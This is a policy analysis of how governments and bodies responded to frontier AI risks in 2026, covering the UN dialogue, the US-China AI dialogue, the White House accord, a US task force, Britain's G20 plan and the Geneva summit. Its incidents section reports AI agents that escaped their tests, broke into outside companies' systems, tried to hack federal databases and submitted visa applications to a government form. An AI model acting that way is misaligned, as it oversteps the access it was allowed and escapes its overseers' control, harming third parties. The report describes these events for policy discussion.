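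When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, British ministers lacked the European Commission's power to fine developers that refuse access. A similar British law might not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain. But it would have given the institute the right to test every frontier model that was offered there, instead of relying on companies to grant access voluntarily.

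## When AI incidents alarmed governments in 2026, did they turn to these bodies?

Governments mostly turned elsewhere. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, the United States and China agreed on their own channel, six American companies signed new promises at the White House, and Britain took its proposals to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. None of these plans gives a stated role to the Report, the Network or the Seoul commitments. The UK institute was the exception, as its warnings shaped what the British prime minister asked of other countries.

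The incidents were a fair test of the open-channel claim, because a channel that governments keep open for later should be useful when they are worried. In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress on global AI governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. They devoted a chapter to preparing for one.

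### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that agents also tried to hack into federal databases. In October it emerged that an Anthropic test model had sent the US State Department 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The known damage was limited, but the companies had lost control of some of their agents.

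### The UN dialogue in July

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, so its participants were not reacting to the incidents, but they were deciding what to build on. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for AI policy, spoke for about 40 countries and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Governments had named different dangers at Bletchley Park. Rösti also announced the dates of the next AI summit.

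Finlay, who co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, did name two of the summits' products. In an article published five days before the dialogue, she listed the Report beside the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety, and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South. Her example of lasting cooperation was the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that governments founded in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. She planned to link the Report and the Network to the UN's work, which was a friendlier reception than they got later in the year.

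### The White House and the companies, August and September

After the attack, the American government dealt with the companies directly. On 4 August it called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to end the confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not published its rules and that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Because the rules are unpublished, other governments cannot learn much from them.

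In September some of the companies' leaders called for slower AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. In a November sequel he set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026).

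The companies had already promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The new appeals suggest that their leaders did not expect those promises to restrain the industry. Anthropic was in a weak position to invoke the Seoul promises, since it had removed its own promise to pause from its policy in February.

On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of the two companies whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. The Report's latest edition was too old to cover the incidents, whereas the UN's own scientific panel had published its first thematic brief two days before the council met.

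### The United States and China

The most important diplomatic response involved the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits on September 25, and China confirmed it the next day.

The two governments described their agreement slightly differently in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be in November. Both governments also promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also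 reported the November deadline.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of AI. But he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

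The Network is devoted entirely to testing practices, but China is not a member, so the United States needed another forum for talking to it. American officials could still take the Network's July guidance to the Chinese, since the American institute helped write it. That would make real use of the Network, though not publicly. Bessent, however, spoke only of "best practices" and did not say where they would come from.

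The dialogue has only a weak link to the summits. Both countries had signed a text on severe AI risk at Bletchley Park, and supporters of the summits might argue that this made a dialogue easier to start. But the dialogue came nearly three years later, under a different American president, and grew out of a series of presidential meetings that also dealt with tariffs and farm purchases.

### The White House accord

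On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. The guest list in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* shows that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Both of their companies had signed in Seoul.

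| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Six American companies and Trump |
| Dangerous abilities | Each company sets thresholds | Companies monitor their models, notably in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Put right any problem found |
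| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight inside the company | A general promise of accountability | A dedicated team and an independent board committee |
| Models that hack other systems | No specific promise | Controls to prevent it |

The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in some ways. Its signatories promised to let an outsider check their controls, and their promise about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. But the accord lacks the firmest parts of the Seoul text, which were the thresholds and the promise to hold back a model.

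Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards. The signatories could have started from the Network's guidance, which was written for the kind of evaluator the accord requires, but they chose to do the work themselves. Basu's (2026) summary for Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced the terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

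Trump called the accord "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn its measures into laws or regulations, so the accord, like the Seoul commitments, could be a step toward binding rules. It could also be a way to avoid them, a risk that Shaffer and Pollack's work on soft law suggests. If American legislators ever base a federal law on the companies' promises, they could now use this newer set, which the president signed but which contains no thresholds.

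### The American demand for incident reports

In addition to the accord, Trump turned to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On 4 October he announced its leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the government's personnel office. CNN reported that the force would answer to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute.

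The task force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent had already called warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

Even so, within two weeks the task force had told companies to report incidents involving their models and fix the problems. Its members called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the accompanying warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But UA.News noted that the government had not said how it would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

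Clayton went a little further on 17 October, saying that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat" and that a company whose product hacked a website was responsible for the hack. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also said the task force would build on the White House accord.

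This is the closest the Trump administration came to a binding rule in 2026. The summits had little to do with it, since incident reporting was not among the Seoul commitments. California and the EU already had better rules in force, and the task force would be catching up with them.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI models with strong hacking abilities, according to a Reuters story carried by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted the body to set industry-wide containment standards, or rules on how developers keep a model from reaching outside systems, and to keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually be public. In the meantime, they wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected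 from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

Bengio, who chairs the Report, signed the letter. He probably knows the summits' products better than anyone, and he still thought governments needed something new. This does not mean he thinks the Report failed, since the Report was never meant to do this job. The Network is closer to what the scientists described, but it lacks powers and Chinese participation and has published nothing on containment. Such a body might one day grow out of the Network, but it would need powers that no member has so far offered.

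European officials were less convinced that anything new was needed. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. If the Commission keeps that view, it may have little interest in a new international body, at least until another incident shows a gap in the Act.

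### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain started the summits and is the country most likely to defend them, but it chose the G20 for its response. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency next year", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He wanted countries to agree on a single set of global principles and standards, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to LBC.

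He cited the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent, when the G20 formed small working groups to write principles for each country to put into practice. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) also reported that he praised the UK institute and said it worked side by side with the United States and the leading companies. The dispute over the institute's pre-release access to American models became public three days later.

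On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI systems could improve themselves without human direction. He based this on a letter from the UK institute and his conversations with its staff and the heads of AI companies. The institute's directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the same day.

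This is the best example in 2026 of a political leader using something that came out of the summits. Burnham repeated the institute's assessment, including its uncertainty, as the reason for his main foreign policy goal on AI. But this was a British prime minister listening to a British institute, which he could have done without the Network.

The agreement he wants is called the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

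The second and third guardrails would fill gaps in the Seoul commitments, but none of the four guardrails revives the shared thresholds for severe risk that governments planned at Seoul. Burnham's office said the UK institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami in December, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. It did not mention the Network, which the UK institute coordinates.

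Britain had reasons to prefer the G20. China, India and the United States all belong to it, and its leaders meet in person, whereas the AI summits have increasingly become ministerial meetings and trade fairs. All of the Network's ten members except Kenya and Singapore are in the G20, either as countries or through the EU. The British could therefore bring the Network's work into the negotiations without naming it, and some of the standards the institute has promised may well come from that work.

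The plan's prospects depend on Washington and Beijing. Krasodomski wrote in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain could lead on global guardrails but needed both countries on board. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). People familiar with the British discussions expected little progress in Miami, followed by a year of private talks, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting. One of them described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could produce an agreement among middle powers, but it would leave out the governments that matter most for frontier AI.

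The plan also affects British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit, a British law on frontier AI is very unlikely to come before 2028. Burnham's plan implies he thinks national rules work poorly when the technology crosses borders, but waiting for a voluntary text that does not yet exist has become a reason to delay a binding law.

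Britain's government is moving faster on cyberattacks than on AI developers. In November a cyberattack, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, disrupted the work and pensions department. Ministers promised to pass a bill that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that neglect security. The budget also added £500 million to test frontier AI, strengthen cyber defences and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

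### The Geneva summit

The next AI summit comes five months before the Manchester meeting. The Swiss government set the summit's direction in August and planned to spend nearly 6 million francs on it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Switzerland mainly wants to show AI companies that it is an attractive place to work and to advance international cooperation. It will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state, because Rösti thinks this will make the discussions more concrete, as Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* reported.

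Neither aim includes a review of what companies promised in Seoul. Rösti wants as little regulation as possible, and told a technology forum in Bern that companies should set the guidelines for trustworthy AI. He welcomed the American companies' readiness to slow down as a sign that they were managing their own risks. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the goal in Geneva is a joint declaration for countries to develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates will host. That would at least give the series some continuity, which it lacked between Seoul and Paris.

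In a joint motion, members of all six parliamentary groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva AI summit and to give it more money, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They also asked for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, Swissinfo reported in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. By late November the government had asked parliament to accept the motion.

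Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backed the motion, explained his aims in a column for Inside IT, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, along with standards and independent testing. He suggested that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute could become a testing body whose findings are accepted abroad, and that Geneva could do for AI what Basel does for banking rules. His proposals are close to what the Network's founders set out to build, but he did not mention the Network, and Switzerland does not belong to it. The motion gives the Swiss organisers a reason to bring severe risk back onto the agenda, and they have until June 2027 to decide how much weight to give it.
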